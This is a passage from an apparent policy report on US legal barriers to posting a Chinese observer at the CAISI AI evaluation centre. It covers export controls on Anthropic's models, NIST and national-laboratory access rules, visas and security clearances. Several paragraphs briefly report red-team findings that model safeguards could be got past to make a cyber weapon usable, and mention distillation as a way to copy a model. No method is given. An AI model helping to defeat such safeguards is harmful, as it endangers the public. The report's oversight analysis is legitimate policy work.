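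The House also seemed to think that BIS lacked the power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the House saw a need for the bill because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

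The department's best reply may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to compiled object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to source code. The analogy is good but may understate the threat, because distillation can be automated.

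The risk of distillation is a weak reason to exclude an observer in particular. One person at a CAISI terminal, with colleagues nearby and a record of every prompt, is unlikely to collect enough answers to train a competitive model. The host could also cap the number of prompts.

Rozenshtein considers two narrower theories. The first is that Commerce could control the models' weights, which best fit the definition of technology. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so this control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some of those best placed to repair the safeguards. The second is that Commerce could control particular dangerous answers, on the view that an answer can itself be technology. But the June letter named the models as the controlled items and did not single out any category of answer.

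Anthropic might also have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible. But it is hard to argue that Anthropic published the software while also arguing that users receive only answers and never the software itself. Anthropic's claim would have been even weaker for Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners.

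If a court decided that model access is not an export, the government could turn to the statute behind the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which lets the President restrict transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. Those sanctions already cover some cloud services. According to Harvard Law Review, the statute would be an even weaker basis for the June order, partly because it protects "informational materials" from such controls. An observer agreement that dealt only with the EAR would still leave this option open to the government.

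### The case for acting by letter

Officials said they had tried persuasion first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a similar account, according to Rozenshtein's summary. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

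Anthropic said that the reported technique had exposed only minor flaws, and later that several less capable models could find the same ones. In its view, the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow problem, and had given the company no written evidence.

The disagreement is partly about what export control is for. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability at all. Anthropic's defence depends on the first standard. But nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may get it too late. Hoefer also notes that the second, broader standard is easier to administer, because officials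 don't have to track what every other model can do.

This makes a temporary stop defensible if officials sincerely believed the danger was urgent, but it doesn't explain why they based the restriction on nationality. An American criminal could use a way around safeguards just as well as a foreign one, and the letter left Americans free to use both models. Officials may have chosen nationality simply because export law let them restrict access on that basis. A China-linked group also reportedly gained access to Mythos, which would better explain the focus on foreigners, but Hoefer describes that account as single-sourced, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

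Allies read the order as a warning about their own dependence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Washington can cut allied users off from a leading model overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the United States was deliberately using a "kill switch" against Europe, and thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. Both views can be right, because the order doesn't appear to have targeted allies but still applied to them fully. It would have locked out an allied observer whether or not anyone intended that.

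### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, built its product on Fable 5 and lost access to the model when Anthropic complied with the order. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

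The complaint in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* alleged that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported, and that the models were protected informational materials. The Act exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action, so a challenger has to show that an official had no power to act or violated the Constitution. Showing that the official acted hastily or explained too little is not enough.

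The court never decided the case. Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. One of the firm's lawyers said that companies building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption.

The legal question is therefore as open as it was on 12 June, and it could come up again with the next letter. A court might well not decide it then either, since the department can lift an order before a judge rules. The controls ended only a week after Legion's complaint. An observer's government should not count on an American court to restore access during a six-month posting.

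### The UK institute's access

The UK AI Security Institute is an example of how an order like this affects a foreign government's testers. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. On 9 June its red-team lead said his team had made substantial progress in getting past them, according to The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*. The institute was thus one of the outside bodies best able to help with the problem that worried the US government.

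Three days later it became illegal for Anthropic to give the institute access without a licence. The EAR's definition of a foreign person includes foreign organisations, and the letter made no exception for allied governments. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that the British testers could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses while the ban stood. No report from those weeks mentions a licence for the institute, and the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations, so the institute probably had no access until the controls ended on 30 June.

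Some foreign partners still lacked access to Mythos 5 when the legal bar ended. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it said that day that it had restored the model for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over the rest, including partners abroad.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, reportedly without first giving it to the institute for testing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Similar American organisations got access. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

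Anthropic has not confirmed why it denied Britain access to the model. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times report, some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US administration had asked the company to hold the model back. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from the institute.

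The Mythos 5.1 decision has at least three possible explanations, each requiring a different remedy. If Commerce sent another letter, a licence or an exemption would solve the problem. If officials only made an informal request, there is no legal bar, and the British government would have to persuade the White House. If Anthropic decided for its own commercial or security reasons, even a friendly White House might not be able to help, because no American law obliges the company to give its models to a foreign testing body.

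Outsiders may not be able to tell which explanation is true. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS does not publish its is-informed letters. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it. There is no public evidence of a similar letter about Mythos 5.1, but a company could keep quiet about one to stay on good terms with the government, or let people suspect one when it simply preferred not to share.

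### What a letter could do to an observer's posting

An 18-day gap in access would be only a tenth of a six-month posting, but it could cover an entire pre-release evaluation. A host government could send a letter just before a test it didn't want the observer to see, withdraw it afterwards, and truthfully say that the observer had access for most of the posting.

The observer could probably continue some work while a letter like the one in June was in force. That letter controlled the models and was addressed to Anthropic. It did not clearly forbid CAISI from showing a foreigner the test plans or logs from an earlier evaluation, although the ordinary rules on dangerous technical content would still apply to those records. A similar letter would therefore disrupt an observer who mainly reads records less than one who needs to run the model, though BIS could write a broader letter.

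Commerce could also use a letter to exempt a named observer from a control on a particular model, without waiting for Congress or amending the EAR. Its exemption of 26 June took a similar form, listing approved organisations in an annex and covering their foreign employees without naming each one. The sending government would have to accept that Commerce could remove the observer's name as quickly as it had added it.

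An agreement could make this less arbitrary by requiring the host to tell the sending government when a letter restricts its observer, even if the letter stays confidential, and to give a few days' notice except in an emergency. It could also require CAISI to preserve the records of any test the observer misses. The sending government would then at least know that something had happened in its observer's absence, and could ask to see the records later.

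## Admission of foreign nationals to NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories

An observer at CAISI also needs permission to enter the building. No statute appears to bar a Chinese citizen from NIST. The Commerce Department controls admission through an internal order, so its officials could admit the observer on their own authority. The Energy Department's laboratories are harder to enter. Since April 2025, Congress has barred Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the three that design nuclear weapons, unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver.

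The Energy Department does some testing that CAISI can't easily do alone. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether Claude models reveal dangerous nuclear information. An observer admitted only to CAISI would miss these tests.

### How NIST admits a foreign guest

The Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021), an order that covers the whole department, including NIST, divides foreign nationals by length of stay. A "visitor" can stay for up to 14 days in any twelve months and needs one business day's notice and a constant escort. Anyone who stays longer is a "guest", who needs 30 days' notice and a background check. The Chinese observer would be a guest. Days of remote access count towards the total, so the observer couldn't remain a visitor by spending two weeks in Maryland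 and then working remotely. China could send thirteen people for two weeks each, but none would stay long enough to learn how CAISI normally works.

A guest needs a sponsor who is a US citizen employed by the department. The sponsor takes annual training on signs of espionage, is responsible for the guest's conduct and reports anything suspicious. These duties are awkward to carry out when the guest's declared job is to collect information for another government.

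The sponsor describes the proposed collaboration, and a senior NIST official must endorse it as a "tangible benefit to the mission success of the bureau". That benefit is easy to show for a guest researcher who will help with an experiment. The observer, however, comes to check on CAISI, and the United States benefits mostly by getting a reciprocal place for an evaluator in Shanghai. An official could reasonably count that as a tangible benefit, but a written instruction from the Commerce Secretary would make the endorsement much easier to sign.

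The background check for someone new to the United States covers FBI fingerprint records, the terrorist watch list and immigration records, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs its own check. These are mostly American records, so they would reveal little about an evaluator who has spent their career in Beijing. A guest who refuses the check loses access under the certification that the Department of Commerce requires sponsors to sign. China would therefore have to let the FBI fingerprint its official, and it might ask to fingerprint the American in Shanghai in return.

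A security office then weighs the risk, considering the guest's citizenship, residence and place of birth, and what the guest could see. A Chinese-born evaluator with a British passport, who would avoid much of the deemed-export rule, could still look risky because of their birthplace. If the office refuses, a senior NIST official can appeal to the department's Director for Security, but the order gives no appeal to the guest or the guest's government.

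The observer must sign a list of conditions within three days of arrival. Guests normally have an escort or someone watching them. A guest who stays more than 179 days can qualify for a credential to move alone, during working hours, around their assigned workspace and open areas such as the cafeteria. A six-month posting is just long enough. The observer can't use a phone or laptop near sensitive material without permission, and would probably have to take notes by hand or on a NIST computer.

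The biggest obstacle in the order is the sponsor's duty to keep guests away from anything classified, proprietary or not for public release. Most of the test plans and logs that the observer wants to read fall into the last category. The sponsor can show them if the information's owner or originator consents in writing and any necessary export licence is in place. CAISI could presumably consent for a plan that its own staff wrote, but it would have to ask the developer for consent to show a developer's documents. It would need to collect these consents before the observer's first day.

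The department could also exempt the observer from parts of the order. The head of NIST can ask the Director for Security for a waiver in writing. The order already exempts foreign port officials who inspect the department's research ships under international law, because their governments don't have to name them in advance. Those inspectors come aboard briefly and aren't there to read files, so the exemption is a weak precedent for an observer's office in Maryland. But it shows that the department can write an exception for foreign inspectors without going to Congress.

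### NIST's risk matrix and the dispute of 2026

NIST reviews a guest's research and affiliations as well. *Safeguarding International Science* (Strouse, Wood et al., 2025) describes NIST's framework for these reviews and suggests that doing them before the background check can save money. The November 2025 edition added a risk matrix. According to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a news outlet near NIST's Colorado campus, the matrix treats research or affiliations with universities or military bodies in seven "foreign countries of concern", including China, as signs of high risk.

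An evaluator sent by the Chinese government would very likely have studied or worked at a Chinese university, and so would start the review with a high-risk mark. The evaluator could still be admitted, since Strouse and colleagues want reviewers to weigh risk against benefit and include a template for a plan to limit what a guest can access. But NIST designed the review for scientists whose links to a foreign government might be hidden or incidental, and this observer would be visiting openly on behalf of one.

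Concentrating on foreigners can also leave gaps in what an agency knows about domestic researchers. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that NIST required fewer disclosures from American associates than from foreign ones. NIST also lacked information about whether domestic researchers had joined foreign talent programmes, through which governments recruit researchers, sometimes with malign intent. NIST officials blamed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had been slow to issue disclosure forms and guidelines.

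In early 2026, NIST began tightening access without publishing new rules. Around January, it restricted after-hours and weekend entry for all non-citizens, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026). That would matter to an observer, because automated evaluations can run overnight and may need attention on weekends.

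On 12 February, Boulder Reporting Lab reported much broader changes. International graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two-year access agreements, with a possible one-year extension. Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, would have to approve every agreement personally. Reviews would start with people from "high risk" countries, including China, by 31 March, and finish with those from close allies by the end of the year. A government official estimated that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of whom might be students or postdoctoral researchers. Scientists warned that the three-year cap would shut out most foreign doctoral students, since a science doctorate takes five to seven years.

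Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported that the three-year limit would include time already spent at NIST. NIST scientists believed the policy applied even to permanent residents, but they had seen nothing in writing. Some learned that their permission to work would now expire on 31 March.

A three-year cap wouldn't affect a six-month observer, but the reported requirement for Burkhardt's approval would let one political appointee refuse the posting. The rules also reportedly required laboratory leaders to show that no qualified American was available before hiring a foreigner. Applying that requirement to an observer would make no sense, because no American could do the job.

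NIST told journalists on 17 February that it intended its foreign associate programme for short-term collaborations and that it was still developing the criteria. Staff told Boulder Reporting Lab that managers were already applying them.

Two days later, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney sent a letter demanding that Burkhardt stop until Congress could consider the changes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked whether the policy covered only NIST or the whole Commerce Department, and whether scientists could appeal on behalf of a visitor, and they set a deadline of 25 February. According to Physics Today, NIST had not answered by the end of that day, although a NIST physicist said that managers had begun telling staff the decisions weren't final.

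Burkhardt told researchers in a 6 March email that NIST had no explicit ban on associates from any country and no mandated limit on how long they could stay, and that it was still reviewing its security protocols. Boulder Reporting Lab found that supervisors were telling foreign researchers the March deadline no longer applied, but that NIST had not restored the agreements it had already shortened. At a Senate hearing on 5 March, the nominee for NIST director, Arvind Raman, said he knew of the policy only from press reports.

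NIST doesn't appear to have published final criteria since then. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management* page still applied the 2021 order, so that order remains the written rule for admitting guests. The unwritten practice may be stricter. Unwritten rules are a particular problem for a government negotiating an observer's terms, because it can't ask for an exemption from a rule it hasn't been shown. An agreement would need to fix the length of the posting and name the official who can end it, regardless of changes to the general policy.

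### The statutory bar at the nuclear-weapons laboratories

Section 3112 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 prohibits the Energy Department from admitting any citizen or agent of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) or to the plants that make nuclear weapons, except in areas open to the general public. The prohibition took effect on 15 April 2025.

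The word "agent" plausibly covers any evaluator who reports to Beijing, so China might not be able to avoid a citizenship rule by sending someone with another country's passport.

The Energy Secretary can waive the bar for an individual after certifying to the congressional defence committees that admitting the person is in the national security interest. The committees don't have to approve the waiver. If the President had just signed an observer agreement, the Secretary could make that case, but would have to make it for each observer by name, to members who had recently voted for the ban. The waiver also covers only entry to the laboratory, and wouldn't let the observer into a classified test.

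An agreement should probably exclude these three sites. The tests there concern nuclear weapons, and even a description of what a model got right could be secret. CAISI might instead tell the observer that a test had taken place and whether the model had passed, though the observer would have to trust CAISI's account.

### Access to the Energy Department's other laboratories

No statute of this kind applies to Chinese citizens at the 14 of the department's 17 national laboratories that don't design nuclear weapons. Admission there depends on the department's Order 142.3B, which covers unclassified access by foreign nationals and works much like the Commerce order. A laboratory employee acts as host, and specialists in security, export control and counterintelligence review the request. For people from countries the department considers sensitive, including China, the reviewers also check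 government records. A separate departmental risk matrix limits work with China and a few other countries on certain emerging technologies, which probably include some advanced AI.

In a January letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026), Cotton and ten other Republican senators told Energy Secretary Chris Wright that his department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to its laboratories in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents. They asked him to end the practice, mainly to protect the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI at the laboratories.

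Cotton and Mike Lee wrote again on 23 June (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). They cited the department's data for fiscal 2025, which showed approximately 1,900 short visits and 1,300 long research assignments by Chinese nationals, and 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal employment. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

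Adding these figures together would be misleading because one person may make several visits, and one remote user of an X-ray source may log in many times. The figures also don't measure how much sensitive material anyone saw. The senators asked Wright how many Chinese nationals had access to controlled technology, which suggests they didn't know.

Their January letter gives three reasons why vetting isn't enough: there are too many people for the counterintelligence office to check, applicants can conceal ties to the Communist Party, and Beijing can pressure even independent scientists into handing over what they learn. The first two are weak objections to admitting a single observer whose employer is already known. The third is much stronger, because the observer will certainly tell Beijing what they learn. Whether to admit the observer therefore depends almost entirely on what the host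 lets them see.

The Energy Department has usually defended foreign access by pointing out that most work at its civilian laboratories is unclassified and intended for publication, that specialists vet visitors in advance, and that American science needs researchers from abroad. This is a good reason to let a Chinese physicist use an X-ray source if anyone can read the results a year later. The argument is much weaker for letting a foreign observer watch tests of unreleased models, because CAISI and the developers may never publish the results.

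Paul Dabbar, the Energy Department's under secretary for science in the first Trump administration, recommended a default ban on Chinese nationals, with waivers, when he testified to the Senate energy committee in early 2025 (South China Morning Post, *US should consider barring Chinese citizens*). According to the opening statement in the U.S. Senate hearing record, the Communist Party has used recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program to take American research. Such schemes can also recruit American citizens, which a ban based on nationality would not prevent.

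### The GATE Act

The U.S. Congress' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, would extend a statutory ban to all 17 laboratories. The ban would cover citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to the bill's announcement, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Colleagues* (2025). It would apply to short visits as well as to "assignees", who have access for more than 30 consecutive days. Access includes information and technology, so the ban would also cover observers who log in remotely. US citizens and permanent residents would be exempt, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *GATE Act of 2025*.

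The bill would also end access that a laboratory had already approved. A Chinese observer halfway through a posting at Oak Ridge, for example, would have to leave when the bill became law unless they got a waiver.

Under the House version, the Energy Secretary could grant a waiver after consulting the department's intelligence chief and finding that the benefits outweigh the national security and economic risks. The department would have to tell Congress within 30 days of each waiver, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). This waiver would be somewhat easier to use than the one at the weapons laboratories, because the Secretary could admit the person before informing Congress.

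Neither chamber has passed the bill. Cotton introduced the Senate version on 11 March 2025. By June 2026 Democrats on the energy committee were blocking it, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on 13 August 2026. The American Institute of Physics's legislative tracker, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no co-sponsors for it. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Supporters could reintroduce them or attach the text to an annual defence bill, which is how the bar at the weapons laboratories became law.

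The GATE Act wouldn't apply to NIST, which belongs to a different department. It could still affect a CAISI observer, because CAISI sometimes needs expertise from an Energy Department laboratory. If part of an evaluation took place at one, the observer would need a waiver to watch that part.

### The moratorium of 1999

Congress has closed the weapons laboratories to some foreign visitors once before. In May 1999, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information about American thermonuclear weapons, partly from the laboratories. That October, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000, Congress imposed a moratorium on visitors from every country on the Energy Department's sensitive list, which included India and Israel as well as China and Russia.

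Congress meant the moratorium to end once the heads of the FBI and CIA and the department's counterintelligence chief had certified that the visitor programme was sufficiently safe. Until then, the Energy Secretary could waive it for individuals. The waivers mattered because the laboratories were helping Russia secure its nuclear material, which required Russian scientists and officials to meet American ones.

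The evidence for the closure was mixed. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for errors and unsupported conclusions. Congress closed the laboratories to a large group of foreign visitors after a scandal centred on the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, but Lee was a US citizen, so the ban would not have applied to him. He eventually pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. This does not show that the foreign visitors were harmless.

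Congress could likewise shut down an observer programme within months over a spy case unrelated to the programme. Congress could limit the damage by specifying in advance, as the 1999 act did, who must certify what before visits can resume. The 2025 bar has no such provision for ending.

### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment is probably the best-known American restriction on scientific cooperation with China, but it doesn't apply to NIST. Representative Frank Wolf added it to a 2011 spending law, and Congress has renewed it in annual spending laws since. It bars NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, in later versions, the National Space Council from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

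An agency can proceed if it certifies to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that the activity carries no risk of transferring technology or information with security or economic implications. It must also certify that the activity won't knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human-rights abuses, and it must consult the FBI. The agency would have trouble certifying that there is no risk of such a transfer if an observer reads model logs.

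The amendment could still affect who negotiates the agreement. To help design an observer exchange with China, the White House science office would need a certification or a specific act of Congress. The amendment does not name the Treasury Department, which has a leading role in the Super Intelligence Dialogue, or the Commerce Department.

The science office tested the restriction almost immediately by spending about $3,500 in 2011 on meetings with Chinese officials about innovation policy. The Justice Department considered this lawful because it believed Congress could not stop the office from conducting diplomacy for the President. Congress's auditors found that the office had spent the money illegally, and the courts never settled the question. The Justice Department's argument might protect officials who negotiate an observer agreement, but it is much less clear that hosting an evaluator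 for six months counts as diplomacy.

Congress could extend the amendment to NIST by adding a few words to the annual spending law, which funds NIST as well as NASA and the science office. Because the restriction applies to spending, it could take effect while an observer was already at work.

### Refusing or revoking a visa

A consular officer who suspects that a visa applicant will commit an export violation must refuse the visa, even if the violation would be only "incidental" to the trip. An observer who comes to check safety tests could therefore be ineligible if the officer expects their reports home to include controlled technology.

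The best solution is to settle the export question before the visa interview. If BIS has already licensed the releases or confirmed that an exception covers them, the observer isn't coming to break export law. Otherwise, the government could use its waiver for temporary visitors.

NIST's guest researchers often come on exchange-visitor visas. A 2020 presidential proclamation suspended entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. Many leading Chinese universities do some military research, so the proclamation might bar an evaluator from one of them. An observer on official duty would fit better in the A-2 category, for employees of foreign governments, which the proclamation doesn't cover. A-2 applicants are exempt from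 many of the ordinary reasons for refusal, but not from those that concern espionage and technology export.

In sensitive technical fields, consular officers can send a visa application to Washington for a security review called Visas Mantis. The review can take weeks or longer, so an observer who applied shortly before an evaluation could miss it. Even if the observer has a visa, border officials make the final decision on entry, as the Department of Commerce notes in its access order. The State Department can also revoke a visa after issuing it, and American courts rarely review a consular refusal. If its observer were kept out, the sending government could do little except invoke the agreement or treat the American observer in Shanghai the same way.

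## US security clearances, classified evaluations and foreign-agent law

A guest badge admits the observer to unclassified rooms, but some of the tests most important to observe take place in classified ones. A Chinese official cannot get an American security clearance under the ordinary rules. Most of those rules are presidential orders and policies, so the President could change them without Congress. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which Congress protects by statute. Two other laws, one on foreign agents and one on sensitive data, could also affect an observer who reports to Beijing, but both have exceptions that should cover an observer whom the two governments openly acknowledge.

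### Why a test of a commercial model can be secret

A 2009 executive order by President Barack Obama lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. A test of an AI model can therefore be classified even if anyone can buy access to the model. A government chemist's test question about a chemical weapon reveals which step the chemist thinks is difficult, and the answer key reveals how to get past it. Officials can also classify a set of public facts if together they reveal something new, as a well-chosen set of weapons questions might.

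Evaluation logs can be secret too. If a cyber evaluation uses an unreported flaw in software that the military runs, anyone who reads the log learns about the flaw. Companies can't easily run such tests themselves. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and secure computing among the federal capabilities that no private company can replicate.

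Nuclear weapons information is subject to a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified, so the information is secret before any official reviews it. The government has long held that this includes facts a private person works out alone. In 1979 it got a court order to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the point. If the government is right, a commercial AI model's answer could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it.

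### Which evaluations are classified

Official documents show that classified testing is possible but identify few actual cases. NIST says only that CAISI's agreements with developers "support" such testing, which means that a developer has agreed to the possibility. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), however, reported that the models "will be tested" in classified environments. According to NIST, CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies, and evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests. Some of them probably bring classified questions, but NIST doesn't name any.

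The evidence is firmer for cyber capabilities. President Donald Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

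The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber agency lead this work, and NIST's director has only a consulting role. An observer at CAISI might therefore be in the wrong agency. Beijing would also find it hard to know what to ask for, because the US government isn't publishing the framework for these voluntary reviews. Only participating companies will know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

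The Energy Department's position is less clear. In a 2024 memorandum, President Joe Biden told it to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests of whether models increase nuclear risks. Trump rescinded that memorandum on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered intelligence and defence officials to write standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels". Its public text does not mention nuclear testing, and a classified annex was to follow. The department had earlier done such tests with Anthropic, and Axios reported in 2024 that they took place in a top-secret environment.

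### Where a Chinese observer fails the clearance rules

President Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) set the basic standard for security clearances. It covers "employees", a term that includes people assigned to an agency, so CAISI could at least argue that a posted observer can apply for a clearance.

A Chinese official's application for a US security clearance would fail immediately. Only US citizens are eligible for full access to classified information. Their history must also show loyalty to the United States and freedom from conflicting allegiances, and any doubt counts against them. A Chinese official would fail this test too, because the job requires allegiance to China.

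The order also lets an agency give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific programme, if the agency has compelling reasons connected with its mission. CAISI might give as its reason that the posting secures an American evaluator a place in Shanghai. But the access cannot exceed the level that the United States has decided it can release to the person's country. The government does not publish its limits for each country, though it is hard to imagine that China's would include American tests of cyber weapons. Investigators must also be able to examine the past ten years of the person's life, which would require the Chinese government's help if the person spent those years in Beijing.

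An agency head can make exceptions to these limits to further "substantial national security interests". The Commerce Secretary could therefore in theory admit the observer to a classified session that used only Commerce's own information. If the questions came from the NSA, the NSA would have to agree to their release.

Even a Chinese observer with a clearance would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would bar the observer from including classified material in reports to Beijing. The US government could remove this restriction by making Beijing an authorised recipient, but it would first have to decide to tell China what the test contains, and once it had, clearing one Chinese official would add very little.

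### Releasing secrets to another government

The United States has a separate procedure, the National Disclosure Policy, for deciding whether to release classified military information to foreign governments. The Department of Defense applies the policy through its *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). An official of the body that produced the information can release it only for a clearly defined benefit to the United States, and only up to the level allowed for the recipient country. *Delegation of Disclosure Authority Letter*, from the defence purchasing reference site AcqNotes, adds that the benefit must be at least equal to the value of the information.

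A reciprocal view of Chinese testing might meet that standard if the Chinese institute showed its American counterpart something of similar value. The next condition is harder to meet, because the receiving government has to give a security assurance for the people who will see the information. This works for Britain or Japan because they want to keep the secret from the same adversaries as the United States. China, however, would be promising to protect American secrets whose main purpose may be to give the United States an advantage over China.

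The policy also bars Pentagon officials from making a proposal that could lead to the release of classified military information until someone with the right authority has approved it. An American negotiator could not offer to let the observer watch a classified NSA test before getting permission.

The Department of Defense already hosts foreign officials in roles similar to the observer's. A foreign liaison officer works at an American defence site while representing their own government, whereas an exchange officer performs duties for the host. The department's *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005) generally requires such postings to have a legally binding international agreement and an American contact officer who controls the visitor's access. The department may not make exceptions to the disclosure policy to accommodate a posting. The NSA is part of the department, so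 an observer there would come under this directive. CAISI is outside the department but could copy the arrangement.

A disclosure letter would specify which categories of information staff may show the observer. AcqNotes warns that the letter itself cannot be given to foreign nationals, so an observer would not know whether staff refused a request because of the letter or improvised the refusal. The agreement could solve this by including a shared list of what the observer may see.

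Section 783 of title 50 of the US Code forbids federal employees to give classified information to someone they know represents a foreign government, and forbids the representative to receive it. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison. The statute exempts disclosures that the President or the head of the agency has specifically authorised. An evaluator at CAISI and the observer should therefore both insist on seeing that authorisation in writing.

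The President could lift all of these restrictions except those on Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information* (1996) requires the President to set the procedures for access "by Executive order or regulation", and the President also sets the disclosure policy.

### Nuclear weapons data

The President has much less freedom with Restricted Data. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code bars the Energy Department from letting anyone see it before an investigation of the person's character, associations and loyalty. The department can make an exception that is "clearly consistent with the national interest". But an observer who reports home is passing information to a foreign government, and the Atomic Energy Act has separate conditions for sharing Restricted Data with another nation.

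The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* lists those conditions. One route covers peaceful uses of atomic energy and excludes weapons design. Two more are open only to countries that contribute substantially to mutual defence with the United States, which rules out China. Congress added another in 1994, for purposes that include "the verification of a treaty". For that last route, the President must find that sharing the data will promote both countries' security interests without unreasonable risk. The route also requires a formal agreement for cooperation, which Congress has time to review before it takes effect.

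The wording does not limit this route to nuclear treaties, so an AI treaty might qualify. However, the President may share only data necessary for verification, and it would be hard to argue that an observer needs to know how a bomb works to check whether an AI institute tests models honestly.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* (2025) bars the International Atomic Energy Agency from inspecting a national security laboratory until the Energy Secretary certifies that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data. Congress first passed this rule in 1996 and moved it to a new place in the Code in December 2025. The rule doesn't apply to Chinese observers, but Congress could easily require the same certification for them.

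| Obstacle | Why the Chinese observer fails | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Is a foreign citizen who works for a foreign government | The President, by amending the 1995 order |
| Limited access for non-citizens | The information is probably not releasable to China | The agency head, for the agency's own information |
| Disclosure policy for military secrets | The benefit is uncertain and the security assurance is weak | The Defense Secretary, the interagency disclosure committee or the President |
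| Restricted Data | No agreement for cooperation allows it | The President, through an agreement that goes before Congress |

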